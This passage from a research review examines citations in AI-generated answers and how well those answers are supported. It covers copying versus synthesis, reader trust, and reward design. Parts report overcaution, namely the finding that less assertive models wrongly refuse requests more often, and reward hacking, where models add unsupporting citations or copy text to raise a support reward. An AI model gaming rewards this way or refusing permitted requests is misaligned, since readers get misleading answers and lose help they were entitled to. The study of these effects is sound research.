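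Sentences that combine sources are especially hard to cite after they are written. In the researchers' example, the claim that Z is X's maternal grandfather follows from two facts in separate sources, that Y is X's mother and that Z is Y's father. Neither source supports the claim alone, and Y does not appear in the sentence. A system that tests sources one at a time will reject both. Testing combinations quickly becomes computationally demanding, since ten candidate sources have 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets. A model that writes the sentence from the two quotations already has the right pair.

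Vertex scored each source separately, and Gemini gave each sentence at most one citation. The researchers tuned Vertex to produce about as many citations per sentence as the entailed answers had, but it gave some sentences several citations and left 38% of sentences with none. Only 3% of the entailed sentences had no citation. The researchers suggest splitting a sentence into smaller claims and finding a source for each, though they admit that this is difficult when an important step is only implied.

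The timing of the citations may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 wrote one set of answers from memory and the other from quotations, and the two systems used different software to choose citations from different pools of text. Retrieval may matter more than timing, as it did in the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, where both approaches involved a trade-off between coverage and correctness.

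*C²-Cite* (2026) instead trains a model to cite as it writes, linking each citation marker more closely to the content it refers to. This takes one pass, whereas adding citations afterwards takes two.

Starting from evidence also makes the system dependent on its search, which these scores don't reflect. On 300 sampled questions for which it had to find its own sources, the system declined to answer 44, mostly because the search had failed. GPT-4 from memory declined 4 and Gemini 13. When the sources came with the questions, the evidence-first system answered all 300, while the other two declined 28 and 42. The evidence-first system was also slow, because it made ten attempts at each quoted answer and called the model again for the rewrites. The researchers did not consider it fast or cheap enough for a commercial product.

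### The time it takes to check

The researchers timed how long raters needed to decide whether a sentence had full support. Some people read faster than others, so they divided each time by the rater's own average for quoted sentences:

relative time to verify = time for this sentence ÷ the rater's average time for a quoted sentence

Paraphrasing alone raised the time by over 40%, although the paraphrase was meant to add nothing and leave nothing out. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long as quoted ones.

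A quotation is quick to check because the reader only has to confirm that it means the same thing in context. In this experiment, the researchers had matched every quotation to its source by computer and told raters they could trust it to be exact. Readers of a commercial engine usually have no such guarantee. On the other hand, raters saw each source as a short snippet next to the answer, with the cited words highlighted. On a full web page, a reader can search for a quotation but has to hunt for the passage behind a paraphrase, so the gap could be larger in practice.

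Raters took longer over sentences without full support, but their times also rose from quoted to abstractive answers among fully supported sentences, so bad citations are not the main reason for the delay. The number of citations explains part of the rise, since raters had more sources to read for entailed sentences than for quoted ones. But Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer than any of the versions built from quotations.

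The disadvantage of entailed answers is smaller for a whole answer because they are more concise. Raters judged 776 entailed sentences, compared with 1,381 quoted ones. An entailed answer would take less time to check overall if each of its sentences took less than about 1.8 times as long as a quoted one. In the researchers' measurements, which cover only answers with a citation on every sentence, entailed answers took about as long as quoted ones or longer. Paraphrased answers had as many words as quoted answers but no quotation marks to speed up checking.

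Unsupported sentences were also harder to spot in the entailed answers than in the quoted ones. In the quoted answers, about two-thirds of the unsupported sentences had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In the entailed answers, about two-thirds of the unsupported sentences had accurate citations that covered only part of the sentence, so a reader has to open every source and notice what is missing.

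Better models may not help much with this part of the trade-off. Systems newer than the 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini may well choose citations more accurately, but someone who wants to confirm the "No" in the film answer still has to find both nationalities and compare them. Worledge and colleagues expect checking to become harder as models take on more complex questions, unless designers deliberately make it easier.

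The experiment also provides little evidence about how this works in long reports, because its answers were mostly a few sentences long and no conclusion rested on more than a handful of quotations.

### Which answer for which task

The researchers recommend choosing the type of answer based on how much an error would matter and how much the source material needs reworking. They recommend extractive and quoted answers for high-stakes searches where the source text is already usable, such as when a lawyer looks for relevant passages in case documents or a doctor reads patient histories. They recommend abstractive answers for brainstorming or creative writing, where errors matter little and people want something new.

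The difficult tasks are those that have high stakes and also need the material reworked, such as helping a patient understand their medical records. For these tasks, the researchers suggest paraphrased or entailed answers checked by an expert. They don't think any of the five kinds of answer is good enough yet.

The paper's own results cast doubt on paraphrasing for some of these tasks. On medical questions, paraphrased answers were more fluent than quotations but no more useful, and they took longer to check. Simplifying a medical record for a patient, however, is more like explaining something to a third-grader, where paraphrasing did help.

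The recommendations partly rest on a survey of 200 people, split evenly among four generations from Gen Z to baby boomers. The researchers asked where people would look for help with a medical issue, their taxes, a trivia game, and explaining a complicated science topic to a third-grade niece. Only people who had used both search engines and chatbots counted. They preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, because they wanted reliable information, a variety of sources and a clear idea of where an answer came from. They preferred chatbots for lower-stakes ones, because they were convenient and gave personalized answers.

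The survey also offered a third choice, a hybrid such as Perplexity or Copilot, but the researchers left those responses out because few participants had used one. The survey therefore shows why people might want cited answers, but not whether they would choose a generative search engine over the alternatives. The researchers also did not test whether people who got the recommended kind of answer made better decisions.

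For a system that receives varied questions, they suggest matching the kind of answer to the question, so that a request for health advice gets more quotation than a request for birthday party ideas. A system could also let users choose, or mix several kinds in one answer, as journalists do when they quote the important statements and summarize the rest. For the film question, a mixed answer could begin with "No" and then quote only the two passages that give the directors' nationalities.

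## Experiments on attributed question answering and summarization

Worledge and colleagues controlled how freely GPT-4 wrote by changing its instructions. Researchers working on summarization and question answering had already tried other controls. They trained versions of one model on summaries that copied more or less from their sources, penalized copied phrases during generation, or changed the text the model could read. Support usually fell as a model moved away from its sources' wording. But the size of the drop depended heavily on the training data, and some methods improved support without lowering the other measure.

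Depending on the experiment, the other measure was abstraction, whether a reply made sense, or whether an answer contained the known facts, none of which is quite the same as usefulness. The models are also old (most of the summarization results come from BART, which has 406 million parameters), so the percentages below are weak evidence of how often a current system makes mistakes.

### Copying more or writing better

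A summarizer can become more faithful to an article just by copying more of it. *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors are more frequent in more abstractive summary sentences. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared each summarizer with one that copied as much of the article.

They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the article. Worledge and colleagues use the same word for citation recall. One article in their data advises people with bowel disease to drink eight glasses of water a day, eat watermelon and perhaps have a sports drink. The summary "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated" has higher coverage than "Drink plenty of fluids to stay hydrated", although the second is the better summary.

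For their main comparison, the researchers used Gigaword, a collection of news headlines paired with the first sentence of each article. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a copy of BART on each group. Three raters then judged whether the article supported each of 200 headlines per model. Plotting the four models' faithfulness against their coverage gives a curve, and a new method counts as an improvement only if it lies above that curve.

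The last two columns of the table come from drawing straight lines between the four points.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | | |
| Group 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | | |
| Group 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | | |
| Group 4, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | | |
| Baseline, all training data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
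| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. It looks like a clear success, because it raises faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. But its coverage of 79.6% lies between groups 3 and 4, where the curve gives:

86.7 + (79.6 − 73.6) ÷ (86.9 − 73.6) × (89.2 − 86.7) ≈ 87.8

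Loss Truncation is 0.6 points below the curve, and simply training on headlines that copy more would have done about as well. DAE, which trains only on the words that an automatic checker considers consistent with the article, is also below the curve. The selector takes the headlines from all four group models and returns the least extractive one that a support checker accepts. Its headlines copy much less than the baseline's and are slightly more faithful.

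Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods improved mostly by copying more, but their Gigaword figures don't quite support this. The curve is nearly flat between the baseline's coverage and Loss Truncation's, so the increase in coverage accounts for only about 0.6 of the 3.8 points that Loss Truncation gained. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between an unusually weak baseline and the curve. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that neither method beat the simple alternative on Gigaword. On their other dataset, how-to instructions from WikiHow, both DAE and the selector were slightly above the curve.

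The differences in the table are also too small for any one of them to be reliable with this amount of data. A score based on 200 headlines has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points, depending on how often the three raters agree, and the curve also has some error.

Coverage also cannot separate rewording from invention. If a headline includes a name that isn't in the article, both its coverage and its faithfulness go down. The group with the lowest coverage probably contained more such headlines, and a model trained on them would learn to add things. Some of the curve's slope may therefore come from bad training examples, and rewording itself may do less harm than it seems.

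### How fast support falls

One way around part of this problem is to train a model once and change only how it chooses its words. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with a penalty on copied phrases. For each copied phrase, they multiplied the probability of a candidate summary by:

discount = 2^(−(words in the phrase ÷ h)²)

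A smaller h makes the penalty stronger. With h set to 4, copying a four-word phrase halves the probability. Copying two separate four-word phrases cuts it to a quarter, but copying one eight-word phrase cuts it to a sixteenth, so the penalty discourages long quotations most. Inverting the penalty rewards copying.

The researchers applied this to versions of BART for three news datasets. Raters checked one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. The abstractiveness score ranged from 0% to 100% and was higher when a summary shared fewer words, short phrases and longer word sequences with its source. The table shows the percentage of factually consistent sentences, with abstractiveness in parentheses.

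| Training data | Copying rewarded (h = 2) | No adjustment | Mild penalty (h = 4) | Strong penalty (h = 2) | Estimate at 50% abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8% (9.7%) | 91.2% (17.6%) | 87.0% (43.5%) | 76.7% (70.8%) | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 82.2% (26.8%) | 73.5% (37.0%) | 68.5% (56.1%) | 53.5% (76.2%) | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 73.5% (33.6%) | 66.5% (45.9%) | 59.7% (62.3%) | 46.5% (79.7%) | 64.4% |
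| XSum | 51.7% (74.5%) | 45.3% (80.8%) | 43.7% (84.0%) | 40.7% (88.3%) | 56.7% |

Factuality falls from left to right in every row. Linear fits show it dropping about 3 points for every 10 points of abstractiveness on CNN/Daily Mail, 4 on XSum and between 5 and 6 on Multi-News. Summaries of an article about a panda cub at the National Zoo show how the errors arise. The cub made its debut on a Wednesday, in a five-minute live stream. Two fairly extractive summaries got this right, but the most abstractive one said that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the live-streamed birth lasted five minutes.

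The results vary as much between rows as between columns. At 50% abstractiveness, the CNN/Daily Mail model scores almost 28 points higher than the XSum model. The XSum score is a projection, because even a stronger reward for copying only lowered that model's abstractiveness to 55.8%. The gap probably comes from the summaries the models were trained on. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. Ladhak and colleagues avoided the dataset because an earlier study had found unsupported content in almost 77% of its reference summaries.

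The two Multi-News models provide a cleaner comparison. Dreyer and colleagues trained them on the same summaries but gave one 800 words of the source articles and the other only 500. The 500-word model's training summaries more often contained facts from text it was not given, and it was about 4 points less factual at equal abstractiveness. A model seems to learn from such examples to add unsupported facts.

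Factuality also depends on the model. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART and an older system called BottomUp were almost equally abstractive (16.8% and 17.2%), but 91.2% of BART's sentences were factual, compared with 67.3% of BottomUp's.

More rewording didn't always make summaries better. In a separate comparison of informativeness and coherence, people preferred the summaries written with the mild penalty for CNN/Daily Mail, where the unadjusted model mostly copied. They preferred the unadjusted model's summaries for XSum, which was already highly abstractive, and the results for Multi-News were mixed. So a model that copied nearly everything lost 4 points of factuality but produced summaries that people liked better, while the XSum model's summaries became both less factual and less well liked.

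The penalty is an imperfect experiment because it pushes the model toward words it would not have chosen. A model that has learned to paraphrase well might lose less. The penalty also affects only wording, so a summary that replaces "verdict" with "decision" becomes more abstractive without condensing or concluding anything. Such a summary is closer to the paraphrased answers in the GPT-4 experiment than to the entailed ones, and those paraphrases often added little usefulness.

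### What the model has to read

In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Aksitov, Chang and colleagues (2023) varied the model and its evidence but not the wording. They had Google's PaLM, in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, continue 100 conversations about factual questions. A support checker compared each reply with the passage that contained the answer. To measure fluency, they prompted PaLM itself to judge whether the reply made sense in the conversation, a much weaker requirement than usefulness.

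Larger models scored higher on both support and sensibleness, and so did models that picked the most probable next word instead of sampling at random. The researchers found a conflict between the two measures only when they restricted what the 540-billion-parameter model could read. They removed the conversation turn by turn, starting with the oldest, and replaced each turn with a matching share of the evidence, which raised support but lowered sensibleness.

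This trade-off comes from limited prompt space and has little to do with copying. The evidence left no room for the conversation in the prompt, so by the last step the model had a full passage but no question to answer. From the same results, the researchers argue that when space is short, three retrieved passages can give better-supported but less sensible replies than one. PaLM could handle about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and current models can handle far more.

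The ALCE benchmark of Gao and colleagues compares support with correctness. On the ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had been nearly as correct from memory as from passages. On the benchmark's other two question sets it was more correct from memory, though its citations were again much worse:

| Question set | Correctness, from passages | Correctness, from memory | Citation recall, from passages | Citation recall, from memory |
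|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6% | 26.7% |
| Questions with a list of answers | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5% | 10.0% |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1% | 15.5% |

Correctness here is the share of known answers or claims that the response contains, though for lists five correct items are enough for full marks. This measure favors longer responses, and on the ambiguous questions the answers from memory averaged 61 words, compared with 40 for the others. On the list questions, however, the proportion of correct items was about the same either way, so ChatGPT gave more correct items from memory without a higher rate of wrong ones.

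Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. Better passages largely removed the conflict. When they gave ChatGPT the five passages that together contained the most known answers, correctness on the Explain Like I'm Five questions rose from 12.0 to 21.3, above the 18.6 it had reached from memory. On the ambiguous questions it rose from 40.4 to 48.9, and citation recall stayed about the same. A real search engine can't choose passages this way, because doing so requires having the answers already, but the test shows that much of the loss in correctness came from the search rather than from having to cite.

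A stronger model could also benefit from more text. Going from 5 to 20 passages raised GPT-4's correctness on the ambiguous questions from 41.3 to 44.4 and its citation recall from 68.5% to 73.0%. A version of ChatGPT with a longer prompt did not improve with the extra passages.

Shortening the passages had mixed effects. When ChatGPT received summaries of ten passages instead of five full passages, its correctness on the ambiguous questions rose to 43.3, but its citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9%. Lost detail explains this drop better than the rewording in the summaries does, because short verbatim excerpts lowered citation recall even further, to 65.3%. On the list questions, summaries improved both scores.

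In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The study is only partly relevant to the trade-off because it shortens the sources and doesn't change the style of the answer. Keeping just the most relevant passages, about a fifth of the text, raised citation precision on the ambiguous questions from 51% to 69% but lowered correctness from 34% to 25%. On questions about research papers, the same method lowered precision from 48% to 39%.

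When a summary replaced the sources, the checker measured citation precision at 86% against the summary but only 12% against the original text. A system that treats its own summary as a source can therefore look well supported even though readers can't verify most of its citations against the original text.

The 12% figure probably makes the summaries look less well supported than they are. The summaries had no links to their sources, so Mody searched for matching text automatically and accepted a source snippet only if it supported the whole summary passage by itself. A faithful sentence that combined two sources would fail, much as it does under the strict rule for citation precision. The same model found the matches and scored the citations, and no human checked the results, although a second support checker found a similar gap on 100 of the questions.

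### Choosing among several drafts

The most consistent way to improve support with little loss of usefulness was to generate several drafts and pick one. Ladhak and colleagues trained a checker on human ratings and used it to choose among four headlines, each from a different model. To see how much better a perfect checker could be, they also chose headlines using the raters' own verdicts. The Gigaword headlines chosen this way were 98.0% faithful, with a coverage of only 63.6%. So for almost every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, often without much copying. The 98.0% is somewhat inflated because they used the same verdicts to pick the headlines and to score them.

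Aksitov and colleagues generated seven replies to each conversation from different prompts, then selected one. With this selection, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored about as well as the 540-billion-parameter model without it, on a combined measure of support and sensibleness. Simply picking the best-supported reply led to better-supported but less sensible replies than first discarding those that made no sense. Here too, the researchers used the same automatic measures to select the replies and to evaluate them.

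Gao and colleagues had people check the benefit. They sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall:

| Question set | Automatic recall, first and after selection | Human recall, first and after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 75.3%, 83.9% | 74.7%, 79.3% |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 52.8%, 63.0% | 50.8%, 59.7% |

These scores come from human ratings of 100 questions per set. The raters confirmed about half of the gain measured automatically on the ambiguous questions and most of it on the others. Over the full sets, correctness fell slightly, from 40.4 to 40.2 and from 12.0 to 11.4.

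Selection can still favor copying because a copied draft usually passes a support check. The headline selector limits this by choosing the least extractive draft that passes, but how well this works depends on how strict the checker is. At one of the stricter settings, coverage on Gigaword rose from 64.6% to 79.9% and faithfulness from 84.2% to 88.0%. This result is almost exactly on the curve, so the stricter selector did no better than a model that copied as much.

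## What readers' ratings of usefulness measure

The audit and the GPT-4 experiment both measured usefulness by paying people to rate answers to questions they had not asked. The raters had no use for the answers, so their ratings measure how useful an answer looks to someone who will never act on it. Someone rating an answer to "Should wealth be inheritable?" doesn't know whether the asker wanted debating points or an explanation of inheritance tax. Raters often can't tell whether an unfamiliar claim is true, and they lose nothing if it is false.

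*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided one of these problems by having people judge answers to their own questions. Visitors to a public website typed in a question, saw answers from two anonymous systems side by side and voted for the one they preferred. Three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, not counting ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An outsider's opinion is therefore only a rough guide to what the asker prefers. The visitors' votes don't show whether the chosen answer was true or what anyone did with it.

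### Confident answers and careful ones

Raters tend to believe assertive answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those experts found. The crowdworkers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors and were less likely to notice errors in assertive answers.

Rewarding assertive wording would be reasonable if models wrote assertively only when they had good grounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), an automatic measure of assertiveness correlated at 0.55 with people's impressions, but at only 0.064 with the model's internal certainty.

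An engine can gain usefulness points by stating something its sources don't support, and lose them by leaving it out. Readers do lose useful information when the omitted claim is true and relevant, but the rating may also fall when the claim is false and they are better off without it. Part of the measured drop in usefulness ratings as verifiability rises may therefore come from engines overclaiming less.

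In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how readers respond to signs of doubt. They showed 4,927 American adults nine preset questions with answers from Google's AI Overviews, and randomly assigned participants to different presentations of the same text. One group saw statements with valid references highlighted in green and claims that conflicted with other evidence online highlighted in orange. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

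The highlights lowered trust by 0.157 points compared with the plain answers. Trust was also 0.338 points lower when people saw only the orange highlights than when they saw both colors. Doubting a disputed claim is sensible, so the lower trust is no reason to remove the highlights. But training a system to maximize trust scores would reward it for hiding disputes.

Caution can also make an answer actually less useful, in which case a lower rating is fair. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that when models were told to be less assertive, the share of answers that raters marked as wrongly refusing the request rose from 3.5% to 24%.

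Overclaiming could explain more of the trade-off in the audit than in the GPT-4 experiment. YouChat, which had the highest utility ratings, left most of its sentences without full support, so its answers could have contained many confident mistakes. But GPT-4's entailed answers were nearly as well supported as the quoted ones, so overclaiming probably explains little of their gain in usefulness. That is less certain for the answers GPT-4 wrote from memory.

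Unlike the raters in both studies, people who use a search engine see the citations, and this introduces another bias.

### How readers respond to citations

Search Arena collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025, on answers from 12 search systems and one model without search. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a single fact. Miroyan and colleagues analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength, s, and predicts the odds that system A beats system B:

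odds = exp(s_A − s_B + β × d)

Here d is the normalized difference between the two answers on a feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for two equally strong systems.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
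| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 56.8% |

Voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. The number of claims contradicted by the pages cited for them had no significant effect on their votes. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the presence of citations may influence people whether or not the cited pages support the text.

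The last two rows of the table are less certain because they come from only about 800 conversations. If one unit is one standard deviation, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.07, so voters could still care noticeably more about supporting citations than estimated.

The "irrelevant" label also covers more than bad citations. A language model compared each claim with its cited page and labeled the pair as support, contradiction or complete irrelevance, with no option for partial support. Among the pairs labeled irrelevant, the researchers found invented connections and loosely related pages, but also inferences that went slightly beyond the source. The "No" in the film answer could be labeled irrelevant too, because neither director's page supports it alone. Some voters may have been rewarding synthesis, which was then recorded as a preference for irrelevant citations.

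Miroyan and colleagues stress that the coefficients are correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations, and a system that searches more widely may both write a better answer and cite more sources. More citations also didn't always go with a higher rank. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to cite fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet two of them shared the top of the ranking.

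Voters also noticed benefits of search when they could not see any citations. On a general chat site, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the same model without it, hiding the citations. The two were about even overall, with 143 wins for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But on factual lookups, voters significantly preferred the version with search.

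Adding links to an answer while leaving the text unchanged can separate the effect of citations from the effect of a better answer. Li and Aral did this with another group, whose answers included the original reference links. The links raised trust by 0.091 points on the seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.121. These effects are small. A test that reshuffled the group assignments gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.044.

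To test whether links build trust only when they are valid, the researchers replaced one link in seven of the nine answers, using a broken link in five and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant saw the bad link in three of those seven answers, chosen at random. Bad links lowered trust by 0.021 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers concluded that references build trust even when they are invalid.

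That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The test replaced only one link per answer, so a reader who clicked on another would have found nothing wrong. For irrelevant links, the kind that matters most here, the estimate was −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, so the true effect could easily be larger than the whole benefit of having references.

The two answers the researchers left unchanged already had problems. One was about government policy to fight inflation, but it included measures against deflation and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the reference links significantly raised trust in this answer too. Because the researchers tested nine questions separately, one significant result could be chance, but this is a clear example of references making a mistaken answer more credible.

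In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences from GPT-4. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. The citations were either search results for the answer's text or unrelated links taken from other people's questions. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

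In a regression, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but random citations reduced that gain by 0.268, leaving 0.126, about a third of the benefit of relevant citations. The paper describes the gain as holding even for random citations, but it directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked. Those answers with random citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

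The penalty for random citations is itself hard to explain. Participants saw only a small number after the answer and had to hover over it to see the web address. Until they did, random and relevant citations looked the same. They hovered over the citations in just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. If those answers accounted for the whole penalty, their ratings would have had to fall by:

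0.268 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 2.7 points

But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations, and people who found a random link did not trust the next answers less. Most of the penalty is probably due to chance differences between the groups. The regression understates these differences because it treats ten ratings from one person as independent. The low rate of checking is more informative, because if nine in ten answers go unchecked, the quality of the links can have little effect on the ratings.

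Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked citations gave lower ratings. They infer that distrust leads people to check, though checking could also have caused some of the distrust.

### What preference data reward

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward when training a language model. If the people who supply the preferences like citations but seldom open them, the reward model can learn to give answers higher scores for having citations, whether or not the sources support the claims. A support checker instead rewards citations that support the claims.

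The invented potato answer from earlier shows the difference. Its last sentence, about paper bags, had no citation. If the system added a citation there to a page that says nothing about bags, citation precision would fall from 75% to 60%, because three of five citations would support their sentences instead of three of four. F1 would fall from 60% to 55%. A support checker would therefore penalize the addition. Voters like those in Search Arena might prefer the new version, and a reward model trained on their votes would then reward it.

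The evidence that people want more citations is mixed. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, one citation was as good as five. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that people comparing answers to scientific questions preferred fewer but more diverse citations. Experts may see a long string of references as clutter, or the answers with the most citations may have had other faults. Preference data from scientists could therefore train a model to cite less, while data from visitors to a public website could train it to cite more.

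Developers also use language models instead of people to judge answers. Hou and colleagues found that some of these judges' preferences about citations were stronger than people's, even though the judges could not see the sources. The preferences varied with the judge and the data. A judge that sees only the answer can rate it higher because of how its citations look, but cannot check whether the sources support the claims.

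Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced surface biases in reward models to imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in their training data, and concluded that standard training magnifies them. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for citation count.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tracked citations through the stages of training after a model has learned general language. The base models averaged 0.09 citations per output, and the final ones averaged 1.31. Much of the increase came between supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between these two stages, citations per output rose from 0.76 to 1.33, and a score for correct citation format rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

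A stand-in for a reward model favored the later outputs. The researchers tried to match outputs by citation count but allowed a difference of one, so most comparisons were between outputs with no citation and outputs with one. The result is therefore consistent with a reward for the number of citations, but it doesn't show that preference data caused the increase. The later training stage also differed from the earlier one in other ways.

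### Whether readers get the right answer

A better measure of usefulness would be what readers can do with an answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) randomly assigned people to research products with either a traditional search engine or a tool based on a language model, and recorded whether they made the correct decision. On routine tasks, the groups chose correctly about equally often, at 92.3% and 95.3%. On a final task designed to be hard for the language model, 93% of decisions were correct with traditional search and 47% with the model.

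People still strongly preferred the language-model tool, even though it served them worse. On the hard task, 30 of its 51 users asked only one question, and 23 of them got the wrong answer. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same product and feature again. A current system would probably make fewer mistakes.

The experiment compared two kinds of search, so it can't show whether quoting or synthesizing helps people more. The newer audit of AI Overviews used physicians' criteria instead of readers' impressions, but no readers took part. No published experiment seems to have varied how extractive the answers are and measured task success, decision quality or what people learn, though one may exist in a neighboring field.

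Such an experiment would have to measure how often answers are wrong and how often readers notice. The share of readers who end up with the right answer is:

(1 − e) × u + e × c

Here e is the share of answers with a serious error, u is the share of readers who succeed when the answer is sound, and c is the share who succeed despite an error, for instance by checking the sources.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of quoted answers are wrong. Readers have to draw the conclusion themselves, so only 85% succeed with a sound answer, but 40% recover from a faulty one. Overall, 84% succeed. Suppose also that 95% of readers succeed with a sound synthesized answer and 10% recover from a faulty one. If 5% of synthesized answers are wrong, 91% of readers succeed, more than with quoted answers. The success rates are equal when about 13% of synthesized answers are wrong, and at 20% only 78% of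 readers succeed with synthesis.

Usefulness ratings mostly reflect how clear and complete an answer is, because raters can judge those qualities. If raters miss errors, their ratings of synthesized answers could stay the same even if the error rate rose from 5% to 20%.

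## Why a reward for supported sentences favors copying

A reward model trained on readers' votes can learn to favor citations that support nothing. Rewarding answers for passing a support check avoids that problem but creates an incentive to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues argue that this incentive exists for a faithfulness reward, which tests each sentence of an answer against all the retrieved passages. Their argument has three premises: the reward is the share of sentences that pass, copied sentences pass more often than sentences the model writes itself, and a model can copy more without getting better at writing. If all three are true, a model can raise its reward just by copying more.

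This applies to a reward for support alone. If the reward also includes usefulness, synthesis can win, depending on the weights.

### The arithmetic

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the passages. They count all other sentences as authored. A sentence passes if the support checker assigns at least a 50% probability that the passages support it.

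Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored, and that shares s_c and s_a of them pass. The reward, R, is:

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) ÷ n

If ρ is the copied share, n_c ÷ n, then the authored share is 1 − ρ, and:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

The reward is therefore the support rate of the authored sentences, plus the copied share times the gap between the two support rates.

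Take support rates of 0.96 for copied sentences and 0.85 for authored ones. These are close to the rates for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the ambiguous factual questions from the ALCE benchmark. If the model raises its copied share from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward rises from 0.894 to 0.938:

0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.894

0.85 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.938

If a model replaces four of the ten sentences in an answer with copied ones, the other six are no more reliable than before.

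A gain of 0.044 sounds small, but it can matter a lot in training. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original behavior. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R ÷ β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Pham and colleagues used a β of 0.04. At that strength, an extra 0.044 of reward makes an answer about three times as likely relative to the others, since exp(0.044 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 3. (GRPO also rescales the rewards, so this is only a rough guide.)

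The formula is always true, because it only sorts the sentences into two groups. The assumption that the support rates stay the same as the model copies more is less certain. Replacing an authored sentence that has probability p of passing changes the expected reward by:

(0.96 − p) ÷ n

In a ten-sentence answer, replacing a sentence that has a 50% chance of passing with a copied one raises the expected reward by 0.046, while replacing a paraphrase that has a 95% chance raises it by only 0.001. The incentive to copy is therefore strongest for the sentences the checker is least likely to accept, which probably include many that combine sources or draw conclusions.

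### How much more often copied sentences pass

Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, before any training on the reward. The questions came from four collections, including RAGTruth, which has human labels for errors, and ClapNQ, which pairs each question with a single passage. The table averages their results over the four models.

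| Questions | Authored sentences without support | Copied sentences without support | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Like I'm Five | 26.8% | 6.0% | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| Ambiguous factual questions | 19.5% | 5.8% | 3.4 | 13.7 |
| RAGTruth | 10.0% | 4.3% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| ClapNQ | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 4.5 |

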